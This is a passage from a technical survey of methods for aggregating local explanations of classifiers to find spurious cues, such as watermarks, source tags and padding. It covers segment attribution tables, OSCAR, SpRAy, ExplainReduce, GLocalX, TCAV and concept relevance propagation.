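| Word | Occurrences | Anchors | Square root of anchors | Anchors per occurrence | Mor and colleagues' score |
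|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 200 | 14.1 | 0.02 | −0.002 |
| broke | 100 | 80 | 8.9 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| mouths | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

Each summary ranks a different word first, and only the last ranks "broke" first. The results on real data looked similar. For reviews of toys that a model classified as genuine rather than spam, the square root selected "it", "the" and "to" along with useful words, and the average selected "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The new score selected "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", though it also selected "not", "but" and "it".

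In Mor and colleagues' removal test, the average per occurrence did worst, although it had done well in the GALE comparison, probably because the tests differ. The GALE test removed the same number of words from every document, so a rare word at the top of the ranking affected only the few documents that contained it. Mor and colleagues removed a fixed list of 20 words, and removing words that occur once each leaves most documents unchanged. Their test is closer to a deployment review, in which someone reads a short list. But because it averages the effect over every document in the class, finding a rare spurious cue improves a method's score only slightly.

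A short list can still suggest what to test. In a model that classified tweets about the coronavirus by sentiment, "hand" was the top word for positive tweets. The researchers added a sentence about buying hand sanitizers to tweets with other labels, and accuracy fell by 44%. The same sentence without "hand" reduced accuracy by 2%. This is strong evidence that the model treated "hand" as a sign of positive sentiment, presumably because people often mentioned hand sanitizer in positive tweets.

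### Why pixels are harder to average

Pixels, like LIME's regions, do not generally correspond from one photograph to the next, so averaging attribution maps pixel by pixel works only if the same position shows the same thing in every image. It would have worked for the horse tag, which tended to appear in the same corner. But if a watermark scores 0.8 and appears in a random corner of each photograph, the averaged map shows 0.2 in all four corners. If only 20% of the photographs have the watermark, it shows 0.04.

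The deployer can either label the parts of each image and average the attributions for each part, or use images that are already aligned, such as cropped faces or medical scans.

### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average over names. Their method uses a separate model to find named segments in each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". If segment k covers Zₖ pixels and A is the attribution map, the segment's score is

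aₖ = | (1/Zₖ) Σ A(x, y) |,

where the sum runs over the segment's pixels. Taking the absolute value last means that positive and negative pixels within a segment cancel out. A segment with mixed evidence therefore scores lower than one whose pixels all favour the same answer.

Each image produces a table of scores with one row per segment. Relative aggregation averages a segment's scores over only the images where the segmentation model found it. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as 0. In an experiment with horses and zebras, the relative averages were 0.0135 for a watermark and 0.0051 for the mane. If the model found the watermark in only 20% of images and the mane in all of them, the watermark's absolute average would be 0.0027 and the mane's would still be 0.0051, so the mane would rank higher.

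The results also depend on the segmentation model. The researchers analysed 100 photographs of chihuahuas and found that the parts of the face mattered most, with the eyes ranked first. Six attribution methods largely agreed, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. Absolute aggregation ranks undetected segments last, so a segment that is easy to detect tends to rank high whichever attribution method is used.

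People chose the names, which is a more serious limit for a deployment review. The researchers asked ChatGPT for 12 characteristic parts of each class and edited the lists. For the watermark experiment, they replaced "neck" with "watermark". Without that change, the table would have had no row for the watermark. A deployer should therefore add names for likely spurious cues, such as text, borders, people and types of background.

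### The biased-action experiment

The researchers first tried the tables on photographs of six actions, each with a typical setting in the training images. For example, climbers were on rock walls and divers were underwater. The test images showed the same actions in other settings. The researchers trained one network on the original training images. They trained a second on those images and some of the test images, and randomly cropped and flipped its training images.

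They compared both networks' tables for climbing, diving and fishing. The person was the most influential segment in only one of the six tables. For all three actions, the person had more influence on the second network than on the first, and segments such as rock and water generally had less.

One would expect this change if the second network relied less on the setting. Since that network had both more varied images and random cropping, the comparison cannot separate their effects. But in the tables, the second network still appeared to rely heavily on backgrounds, which makes sense because most of its training images still showed the typical settings.

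### Watermarks and the edge objection

In the horse and zebra experiment, the researchers put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs and trained networks on sets with different shares of watermarked zebras. They then made LRP maps of the same watermarked test images for every network and ranked the 12 segments.

The watermark's influence was clear in the tables once at least 15% of the training zebras carried it. Accuracy on the test images stayed fairly stable until that share passed 25%. As the share rose further, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, but the accuracy gap between clean and watermarked test images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At that extreme, the network called an image a zebra if it had a watermark and a horse if it did not.

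This trend partly answers the objection that maps merely mark sharp edges. Every network received the same test images, so a map that depended only on edges would have given the watermark the same rank each time. The rank must have changed because the networks had learned different things. Edges still affected the scores, though. The maps tended to be brightest along segment borders, and the researchers extended each segment by two pixels to include those borders.

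The trend does not prove that the rank measures reliance, because raising the share of watermarked zebras both showed the networks more watermarks and made the watermark a better sign of a zebra. Training other networks with watermarks on horses and zebras equally often would have separated these two effects, but the experiment did not include any. In the cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues, networks trained on balanced watermarks gave the watermark less importance than networks that had never seen one. If that also held here, seeing more watermarks would have lowered the rank, so the watermark's link with zebras is the more likely explanation for the trend.

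The claim that the tables reveal a shortcut earlier than accuracy does is also weaker than it looks. The test images must have had watermarks only on zebras, because a network that used only the watermark classified all of them correctly. On these images, a network that already recognises zebras by their stripes would gain little accuracy by also using the watermark. Measuring how much a watermark distorts the network's scores on horse photographs would have been a more sensitive test, and it might have shown the problem at 15% or below.

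A deployer also has only one network. If the watermark ranks third in its table, she cannot tell whether that is high without knowing how the watermark ranks in a network that does not use it. Hinns and Martens make a similar point about an earlier method, Global Saliency, which averages attribution over one chosen segment. A score of 15, for example, cannot be interpreted without another segment or model to compare it with.

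### OSCAR: comparing three models

OSCAR builds this comparison into the method. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed it to check whether a model relies on features linked to a recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex. It uses three models:

- the test model, which is under review
- a baseline model, trained for the same task on data in which the label and the attribute are approximately independent
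- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself

The procedure divides the aligned images into regions, such as the squares of a grid. For each model and image, it averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions by this average. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one list of ranks per model. Ranking within each image keeps a few maps with very large scores from dominating the result.

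If the test model relies on signs of sex, it should rank regions much as the attribute model does. But the two lists could also be similar because both models respond to the same conspicuous edges. OSCAR therefore removes what each list shares with the baseline, using a partial correlation:

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)],

where T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models and each r is the ordinary correlation between two lists. With r_TA = 0.8, r_TB = 0.6 and r_AB = 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.5 / 0.69 = 0.72. If r_TA were 0.3, it would be 0, because the similarity to the baseline would explain all of the agreement. This is a better answer to the edge objection than the watermark trend, since an edge that stands out equally in all three models contributes little to the result.

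A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the correlation, by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled lists correlate at least as strongly as the real ones. The test probably overstates how certain the result is, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores and shuffling treats them as unrelated. The researchers also resampled the test images 10,000 times to see how much the correlation depended on which images they used.

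OSCAR was tested on hair colour in photographs of faces and on fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In both cases, the test model learned from 10,000 images in which sex almost perfectly predicted the label. The face images, for example, included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The partial correlations were high for two standard network designs, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. For detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, the correlation was 0.89.

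The researchers then increased the rare combinations to as much as 40% of the training images. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, while accuracy on the worst group rose. The plain correlation between the test and attribute models changed less, so the baseline is an important part of the method.

For ResNet50 on faces, a simple classifier could predict sex from the test model's internal features with an AUC of 0.982 when the model was trained on the most biased data and 0.972 when it was trained on balanced data. A model can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it for the task. The partial correlation distinguished the biased model from the balanced one much better.

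OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. In faces, the regions that contributed most included the lower face but not the hair. To test these maps, the researchers reduced the weight of the suspect regions inside the network and increased the weight of regions linked to the task. They compared the results with those from shuffled maps.

| Task and network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy, unchanged | With OSCAR's map | With shuffled maps |
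|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, ResNet50 | 0.96 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Hair, InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.91 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.79 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is good evidence that the map marks regions the network relied on, because changing the weight of those regions changed its decisions. The second row is weaker evidence, since results with shuffled maps varied by about 11 percentage points. For X-rays, changing the weights helped little or not at all. Achara and colleagues suggest that signs of sex are spread across the chest and that fluid does not always appear in the same place, so no fixed map can separate the two well.

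A deployer can use OSCAR to check for a cue that nobody can see, which reviewers of single maps cannot do. But she has to name the attribute, have it recorded for enough images, and train two more models. The images also have to be aligned, which rules out most photographs of wild animals. Taking the median also hides rare cues even more than averaging does. If a corner with a hospital tag ranks first in 5% of X-rays and last in the other 95%, its median rank is last.

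## Grouping explanations into a few strategies or rules

Grouping similar explanations, instead of averaging them, can keep a rare cue visible. If a system classifies some X-rays by a hospital tag, those X-rays may form a small group, and a reviewer looking through their explanation maps would repeatedly see the tag highlighted.

### How spectral relevance analysis forms groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) because reading every map in a collection takes too long. SpRAy handles one class at a time.

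1. Make an attribution map for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance inside each cell. Portrait and landscape photographs then have maps of the same shape.
3. Link each map to the k maps nearest to it, comparing them cell by cell. The researchers set k to log n for n images, or about 6 for 300 photographs. The entry wᵢⱼ of the matrix W is 1 if map i is among the nearest neighbours of map j or the reverse, and 0 otherwise.
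4. Form the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix containing each map's number of links.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from the smallest up, and look for a large gap between one and the next.
6. Use the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the maps, and run an ordinary clustering method on them.
7. Have a person open each cluster and work out what its maps have in common.

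The eigenvalues are useful because they measure how easily the maps come apart into groups. Each eigenvalue λ comes with an eigenvector v, which gives every map a value. If the squares of these values add up to 1, then

λ = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all linked pairs of maps. Suppose the maps form two groups with no links between them. All maps in one group can then share one value and all maps in the other group a different value, so every linked pair has a difference of 0 and λ is 0. The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is therefore the number of completely separate groups.

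For example, suppose maps 1, 2 and 3 all link to each other, and map 4 links only to map 5. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them. If we add one link between maps 3 and 4, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is exactly 0, but the largest gap still comes after the second, which again suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.52 also shows which group each map belongs to, because its values are positive for maps 1, 2 and 3 and negative for maps 4 and 5.

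Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of images.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues for "horse" had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. The clusters showed four strategies:

- a horse with its rider
- the source tag in portrait photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of competitive riding
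- the source tag in landscape photographs

The researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the neural network's maps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The photographs alone did not reveal the tag, which formed clusters only in the maps of the classifier that relied on it.

The eigenvalues can also help a reviewer decide which classes to examine first. Among the 20 classes, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue for the Fisher vector classifier and "boat" the next lowest, followed by a noticeable jump to "car". The classifier recognised horses largely by the tag and boats largely by the water. A reviewer comparing the two systems' scores would have started with other classes, because the scores differed most for classes such as bird, dog and sheep, and hardly at all for horses.

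A reviewer can also infer the wrong cue from scores. Both systems found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but the maps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The network responded to the horse in mid-jump and to the rider's knees, which appear in the same photographs.

A gap between eigenvalues means that the model has several distinct strategies for a class, but it doesn't show whether any of them is sound. If a classifier used snow to identify every wolf, all its wolf maps could look alike and form one cluster with no gap. Similarly, the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on plain sky for aeroplanes was less apparent in the eigenvalues than in a two-dimensional plot of the maps. A reviewer should therefore read a few maps from every class, even where the eigenvalues look unremarkable.

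### The padding cue for aeroplanes

The network accepted only square images, so the researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. This added plain blue bands above and below a photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky.

People had already inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong at the borders. SpRAy flagged the "aeroplane" class because there were large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues. One small cluster contained maps with high relevance along the top and bottom edges.

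Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this suspicion by making the images square in five other ways. They cropped the photograph, mirrored its edge, or filled the added space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Sky blue lowered it least and random noise most, as one would expect if the network had learned to associate a plain, sky-coloured border with aeroplanes.

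Other photographs behaved similarly. Sky-blue bands raised the "aeroplane" score of images without aeroplanes, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. Plain padding also had more effect on the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which were padded above and below, than on the roughly 900 portrait ones, which were padded at the sides. This makes sense because a camera pointed at the sky leaves out roofs and trees at the top and bottom of the picture.

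This is good evidence that the network used the padding, but most of its evidence came from the aeroplane itself, since its maps for aeroplanes were bright mainly there. The test measured changes in the score, not in the answer, so a deployer would still need a spurious score to know how many decisions the padding could change. The researchers warn that a system watching the sky through a camera might raise many false alarms.

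### Position, settings and names

SpRAy put the same horse tag in two clusters because it compares maps cell by cell, and the tag lay in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs. Suppose each map has a total relevance of 1. Two maps have all of it in one cell, on a watermark, but in different corners, and a third spreads it evenly over a horse that fills 100 cells. The distance between the two watermark maps is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, while the distance from either of them to the horse map is √(1² + 100 × 0.01²) = 1.00. Each watermark map is closer to the horse map than to the other watermark map, although the two watermark maps show the same cue.

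A cue whose position varies between images may therefore be split among several clusters or scattered among the other maps. Different cues can also be grouped together, because an ear and a watermark in the same cell look identical after the maps are shrunk.

If each map links to its k nearest neighbours, a group needs at least k + 1 members to be fully separate from the rest. When k is 6, four photographs with the same watermark must therefore also link to maps without it, however similar the four are. A cue that drives 1% of decisions needs about 800 maps to form a separate group, since k is then about 7 and the group needs eight members. Computing 800 maps is easy with relevance propagation, but the deployer also needs 800 images of the class.

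People choose k, the grid, the number of clusters and the method for making the maps. The grid seems to matter little for the PASCAL photographs, where Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells. A later attempt to use SpRAy showed that other settings can matter a lot.

A person must also name and judge each cluster. The computer can group the maps that highlight hurdles, but it cannot determine that a hurdle is not part of a horse.

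### How well SpRAy recovers known groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested whether SpRAy could identify which images had the cue, information the researchers needed to repair the models. The test used data where they already knew which images had it.

They used four kinds of image. In the first, which was artificial, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a red square on a plain background, and the background's brightness was the spurious cue. The others were celebrity faces, microscope images of lymph tissue from two hospitals, and microscope images of ovarian follicles. Except for the follicles, each training and validation set had 1,000 images, 500 per class. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 490 images of each class and contradicted it in the other 10. In the asymmetric version, one class had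 10 such exceptions, and in the other class the cue matched half the images and contradicted the other half.

The table shows how well SpRAy found the exceptions. The last column gives the share of images in SpRAy's group that belonged there, with the corresponding number.

| Images | Spurious cue | True exceptions | Images SpRAy put in the group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark square | background brightness | 10 | 10 | 100% (10) |
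| Squares, symmetric, bright square | background brightness | 10 | 11 | 81.8% (9) |
| Squares, asymmetric | background brightness | 10 | 9 | 100% (9) |
| Faces, symmetric, not smiling | opacity of a watermark | 10 | 30 | 20.0% (6) |
| Faces, symmetric, smiling | opacity of a watermark | 10 | 12 | 58.3% (7) |
| Tissue, symmetric, cancer | hospital's colour tint | 10 | 11 | 72.7% (8) |
| Tissue, asymmetric | hospital's colour tint | 10 | 11 | 81.8% (9) |
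| Follicles, early stage | size | 125 | 92 | 76.1% (70) |
| Follicles, growing | size | 114 | 145 | 63.4% (92) |

SpRAy produced no usable groups for healthy tissue in the symmetric version or for smiling faces in the asymmetric version. It also failed in both versions of a task where the classifier had to recognise blond hair and the person's gender was the cue.

The results were good only when the cue was simple and easy to see. Gender is a much harder cue because a network can infer it from hairstyle, beard, make-up and chin shape, so different maps can highlight different parts of the face. The watermark appeared on every face and varied only in opacity, which left no sharp boundary between the groups. Ten exceptions may also have been too few and too varied to share a recognisable pattern. Small numbers cannot fully explain the poor results, though, because only 71.3% and 64.5% of the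 images in SpRAy's two groups were correctly placed in the evenly divided class of the asymmetric tissue data, which had 250 images from each hospital.

SpRAy sometimes found a pattern other than the one the researchers wanted. In the tissue images, it grouped a few pictures with a black bar across them. In the blond-hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. The study treats these as failures because they interfered with labelling the intended cue. In a deployment review, they could be the most useful result, since the deployer doesn't know the cue in advance. A reviewer would want to know that the black bar appeared in only one class, though someone would still have to test whether the model used it.

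The amount of manual work is a more serious concern. Of the four automatic clustering methods tried, only DBSCAN gave usable groups, and only occasionally, so the researchers drew boundaries by hand around clusters in two-dimensional plots. They also had to choose the network layer at which to calculate relevance, which affected the result more than any other setting. A middle layer worked best for the squares, and one of the last two layers worked best for most other images. Maps that looked clear to a person did not reliably produce good clusters, so the researchers could not easily choose the settings by inspecting the maps.

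The table is optimistic because the researchers knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have reproduced their results. But its standard is also stricter than a review needs. A repair method may need a correct label for every image, while a reviewer needs only enough similar maps grouped together to become suspicious. A cluster of 11 tissue images with three mistakes could be enough, but a cluster of 30 faces in which only six have the bold watermark probably would not be.

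### Shortcut groups

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* points out that SpRAy groups explanations without identifying which groups involve a shortcut. The paper's method uses the same three models as OSCAR: the test model, a baseline model and an attribute model. But it compares them separately for each image, so it can still detect a shortcut that affects only some images.

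Each image receives two maps. The shortcut map marks regions that account for the agreement between the test model and the attribute model, after removing what the baseline explains. The task map marks regions that account for the agreement between the test model and the baseline, after removing what the attribute model explains. In both cases the contribution of region i is

cᵢ = z₁ᵢ × z₂ᵢ,

where z₁ᵢ and z₂ᵢ are the standardised ranks that remain for the two models after this removal. The maps keep only positive contributions.

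A shortcut map can be bright on a region that both models largely ignore. Because the two models' z-scores are multiplied, a region that both rank unusually low (z = −1.5 for each) contributes 2.25, the same as a region that both rank unusually high (z = 1.5 for each).

The method then groups images with similar pairs of maps. It can use k-means, which assigns each image to one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. For example, an image might belong 70% to a pattern centred on the lower face and 30% to one centred on the hair. The main experiments used eight patterns.

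The researchers trained models on five image collections with deliberately strong spurious correlations. In the hair-colour task, most blond people in the training images were women. Among the ten test images most typical of one group, nine showed men, eight showed blond people and the model misclassified nine. Of the eight groups, the researchers displayed only the two with the highest error rates, so this example does not represent the groups in general.

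A test on new images is better evidence. The researchers formed the groups on half of the test images, measured each group's error rate, and used these rates to give every image in the other half a risk score:

risk = Σ (share of group k in the image) × (error rate of group k).

An image that belongs 70% to a group with a 40% error rate and 30% to a group with a 10% error rate has a risk of 0.31. Across the collections and network types, the 20% of images with the highest risk contained substantially more than 20% of all errors. A reviewer who can read only a fifth of the maps would therefore find more mistakes by choosing those of the highest-risk images than by choosing at random.

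Like OSCAR, the method requires a recorded attribute and two extra models, and the risk scores also require correct labels. The test sets contained equal numbers of every combination of class and attribute. A deployer with such data could measure the difference in accuracy between groups without any maps, so the maps are useful mainly for finding where in the image the problem might lie.

The evidence that the shortcut maps mark what misled the models is mixed. The researchers divided each image into 256 regions and masked 32 of them. Masking the regions with the highest task contribution lowered accuracy more than masking random regions in every case except one type of network on skin lesions, so the task maps seem to mark regions the models need. If the shortcut maps were also correct, masking the regions they marked should have reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups.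 It did so in some cases, but the gap grew on the waterbird images. Masking also produces images unlike those in training, so these tests can't settle whether the maps are correct.

### Keeping a small set of local models

Some explanations of one decision can also be used to predict others. For example, the linear model that LIME fits to explain the output for one input can estimate the output for other inputs. If a few such models reproduce most of the system's decisions, a reviewer can read those few instead of thousands of individual explanations.

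*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) describes a way to choose these few local models, called a proxy set. The procedure applies each of m local models to each of n decisions and records the losses in a table with m rows and n columns. The loss is the size of the difference between the local model's output and the original system's. A local model covers a decision if its loss there is at most a chosen tolerance ε, and the coverage of a set is the share of decisions that at least one of its members covers.

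Like SP-LIME, the procedure then builds the set one step at a time, until it has k local models. Each step can aim for more coverage, a lower average loss, or a mixture of both. The mixture is

U = λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × (baseline loss − loss) / baseline loss,

where λ here is a weight between 0 and 1, and the loss for each decision is that of the best local model in the set. SP-LIME's 63% guarantee holds for each version, although for the average loss it applies to the reduction from the baseline.

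The choice between coverage and loss can change which local model survives. In this invented example, four decisions have a tolerance of 0.10.

| Set | Loss on decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 | Coverage | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model A | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Local model B | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.075 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 75% | 0.06 |

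If there is room for only one, maximising coverage selects A and minimising loss selects B. With λ = 0.5 and a baseline loss of 0.40, U is 0.63 for A and 0.66 for B, so maximising U also selects B. Raising the tolerance to 0.15 would increase B's coverage to 100% without making B more accurate. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the deployer also reports the tolerance.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the procedure on 12 datasets. On many of them, five local models approximated the original system's outputs on new data at least as well as a full set of 500. One artificial dataset had four clusters, each generated with a different linear rule, and the procedure recovered four local models that closely matched those rules. This is strong evidence that many local explanations are redundant, at least for data in tables, the only kind tested.

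Coverage and fidelity should be reported separately. On a dataset of incomes, a single linear model for everyone had a lower average loss on new data than the full set of local explanations, but it covered only about 60% of people and described the system poorly for the rest. A deployer who looked only at the average loss would still prefer the single model.

Photographs pose two further difficulties. First, the inputs of a local model must mean the same thing in every image, but LIME's regions do not. Second, the deployer needs a rule for choosing which local model applies to a new image. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the one assigned to the most similar training example, comparing examples feature by feature, and recommend a more suitable measure of similarity where one exists. The deployer might describe each photograph by named properties, such as the amount of snow and the colour of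 the coat, but the local models would then omit any cue that nobody named.

### Merging rules

GLocalX (Setzu et al., 2021) merges if-then rules that explain single decisions into a global set, whereas ExplainReduce keeps some explanations unchanged and drops the rest. GLocalX works only for classification.

Merging rules can shorten a summary and extend it to more photographs, but lower its fidelity. Suppose the rule "if snow covers more than 60% of the ground, wolf" applies to 200 photographs, and the model outputs "wolf" for 198 of them. A second rule, "if snow covers 40% to 60% of the ground and the coat is grey, wolf", applies to another 50, and the model outputs "wolf" for 49. Together the rules cover 250 photographs with a fidelity of 247 / 250, or 98.8%.

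One way to merge the two rules is to drop the condition about the coat, which leaves "if snow covers more than 40% of the ground, wolf". Suppose this rule applies to 300 photographs and the model agrees with it on 270. Coverage has risen by 50 photographs, but fidelity has fallen to 90%. The reviewer reads one rule instead of two, but no longer learns that the coat matters when there is less snow.

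Seppäläinen and colleagues compared GLocalX with their own procedure, ExplainReduce, on rules from a method called LORE. Both matched the full set of rules using very few of them, but the individual rules predicted so weakly that the comparison doesn't help much in judging which method is better. The methods differed more clearly in computing time. ExplainReduce took seconds, while GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

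### A summary that agrees on 96% of decisions

A summary can have high fidelity and still omit the flaw a deployment review is looking for. Suppose a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by coat and muzzle, but answers "wolf" whenever an image contains a certain watermark. If the watermark is rare, a two-rule summary that covers only coat and muzzle will still match the classifier on most images.

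| Photographs | Number | Model's answer | Summary's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, no watermark | 480 | wolf | wolf |
| Husky, no watermark | 480 | husky | husky |
| Husky, watermark | 40 | wolf | husky |

The summary agrees with the model on 960 of 1,000 photographs, so its fidelity is 96%. The other 40 are the ones the model decides by the watermark. A third rule, "if there is a watermark, wolf", would raise fidelity to 100%. But a method that is limited to two rules and selects rules to cover as many decisions as possible will choose the two that cover 480 each.

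Another summary could include the watermark but be wrong about 40 photographs of wolves at dusk. Its fidelity would also be 96%, but unlike the first summary, it would give the deployer a reason to withhold the system. If the first summary instead did not cover photographs with a watermark, it would have 100% fidelity on the decisions it covered and 96% coverage, and neither percentage would show which decisions were missing.

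The result could look even better if the watermark appeared only on wolves in the data, as often happens when a spurious cue enters during collection. The model and the summary would both label all 40 watermarked photographs "wolf", for a fidelity of 100%. The difference between them would appear only when the camera that prints the watermark photographed a husky.

A reviewer should read the cases where the summary and the model disagree as a group. In the table, that means reading 40 photographs instead of 1,000, and all 40 have the watermark. Calculating fidelity separately for each source would also help. If all 40 came from one camera that supplied 50 photographs, the summary would agree with the model on 20% of that camera's photographs and on 100% of those from other sources.

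## Combining explanations through concepts inside the model

Most summaries of explanations across photographs need people to name the parts of each image, because neither pixels nor regions correspond from one photograph to the next. The units inside a network do correspond, because each applies the same weights to every image. A convolutional filter slides over the whole image, so one that responds to a watermark does so wherever the watermark appears. A deployer can therefore average that filter's scores across photographs.

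A layer's activations, which are the outputs of its units, form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A concept can match a single unit or a direction in this space, which is a weighted combination of units. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that a model can also encode a concept across the whole image. Unlike LIME, a direction can therefore represent a property such as a sepia tone.

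### Testing a named concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). A deployer can use it to test whether a classifier's "wolf" score depends on snow.

1. Collect photographs of snow and a set of random photographs. They need not come from the training data, and 30 per concept can be enough.
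2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the snow photographs.
4. For each wolf photograph x, calculate how fast the "wolf" score rises as the activations move slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the list of activations and h turns them into the score.
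5. Report the share of wolf photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has two units and the snow direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (3, 0.25), then S is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2.0. If the gradient for another is (−0.3, 0.1), S is −0.1. The table gives invented values for ten wolf photographs and three concepts.

| Concept | S in the ten photographs | TCAV score | Mean of S |
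|---|---|---|---|
| Grey coat | 0.1 in nine, −0.1 in one | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Snow | 2.0 in six, −0.1 in four | 0.6 | 1.16 |
| Watermark | 3.0 in two, −0.1 in eight | 0.2 | 0.52 |

Each S describes one decision, and the TCAV score combines ten of them. The score counts only signs, so the coat ranks first although its effect is tiny. From the watermark's score of 0.2, a reader would conclude that it counts against "wolf", although it strongly favours "wolf" in two photographs. Kim and colleagues mention that the magnitudes could be used too. A deployer looking for rare cues should at least examine the largest values of S.

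A positive S means that the "wolf" score would rise if the activations became slightly more like those for snow. The photograph itself need not contain snow, so TCAV can reveal a dependence on snow even in photographs of wolves on bare ground, where an attribution map has no snow to highlight. But S is a gradient, so it can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, and its sign then means little.

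Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleading result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras in one layer of a network. It does not show whether the examples represent the intended concept. If all the snow photographs are bright, the vector may stand for brightness. To check for this, the researchers suggest sorting other images by their similarity to the vector. They also describe a relative version of TCAV, which separates two chosen concepts, such as snow and pale sand, instead of separating one concept from random images.

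"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" describes a test of TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions. Each of four networks learned from captions with a different error rate. Their accuracy on photographs without captions then gave a rough measure of how much each had relied on the captions. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people looked at attribution maps for two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is good evidence that TCAV can measure reliance on a suspected cue, although it comes from only four networks.

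TCAV also suggested a reason for errors in a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The model often mistook grade 1 cases for grade 2, and TCAV gave a fairly high score at grade 1 to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the images or the model.

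TCAV cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test. A reviewer of the horse classifier might have thought to test for riders, saddles and grass, but probably not a source tag. In the experiment on dog-breed classifiers described earlier, people who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model only after a hint.

### Maps for one unit at a time

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) starts with the model's own units instead of a list of concepts. Its method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), works like LRP but keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit.

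In the earlier LRP example, two neurons had relevances of 4 and 2. Propagating only the first neuron's relevance backwards gives pixel p a relevance of 3 and pixel q a relevance of 1. Propagating only the second neuron's relevance gives p −1 and q 3. The two maps add up to the ordinary LRP map, in which p has 2 and q has 4, but they also show that p's relevance is positive through one neuron and negative through the other.

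Adding up the scores in a unit's map gives the unit's contribution to that decision. A deployer can build a table with one row per photograph and one column per unit, and apply any of the averages described earlier to it. SP-LIME could also work on photographs using this table, because each column now refers to the same calculation in every row.

To find out what a unit represents, CRP's companion method, relevance maximisation, gathers the images in which the unit contributed most to the output. It is more common to gather the images that activate the unit most, but a unit can be active without affecting the decision. In one network, four filters responded to buttons. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons counted in favour, the filter for keyboard layouts counted against, and the fourth contributed nothing.

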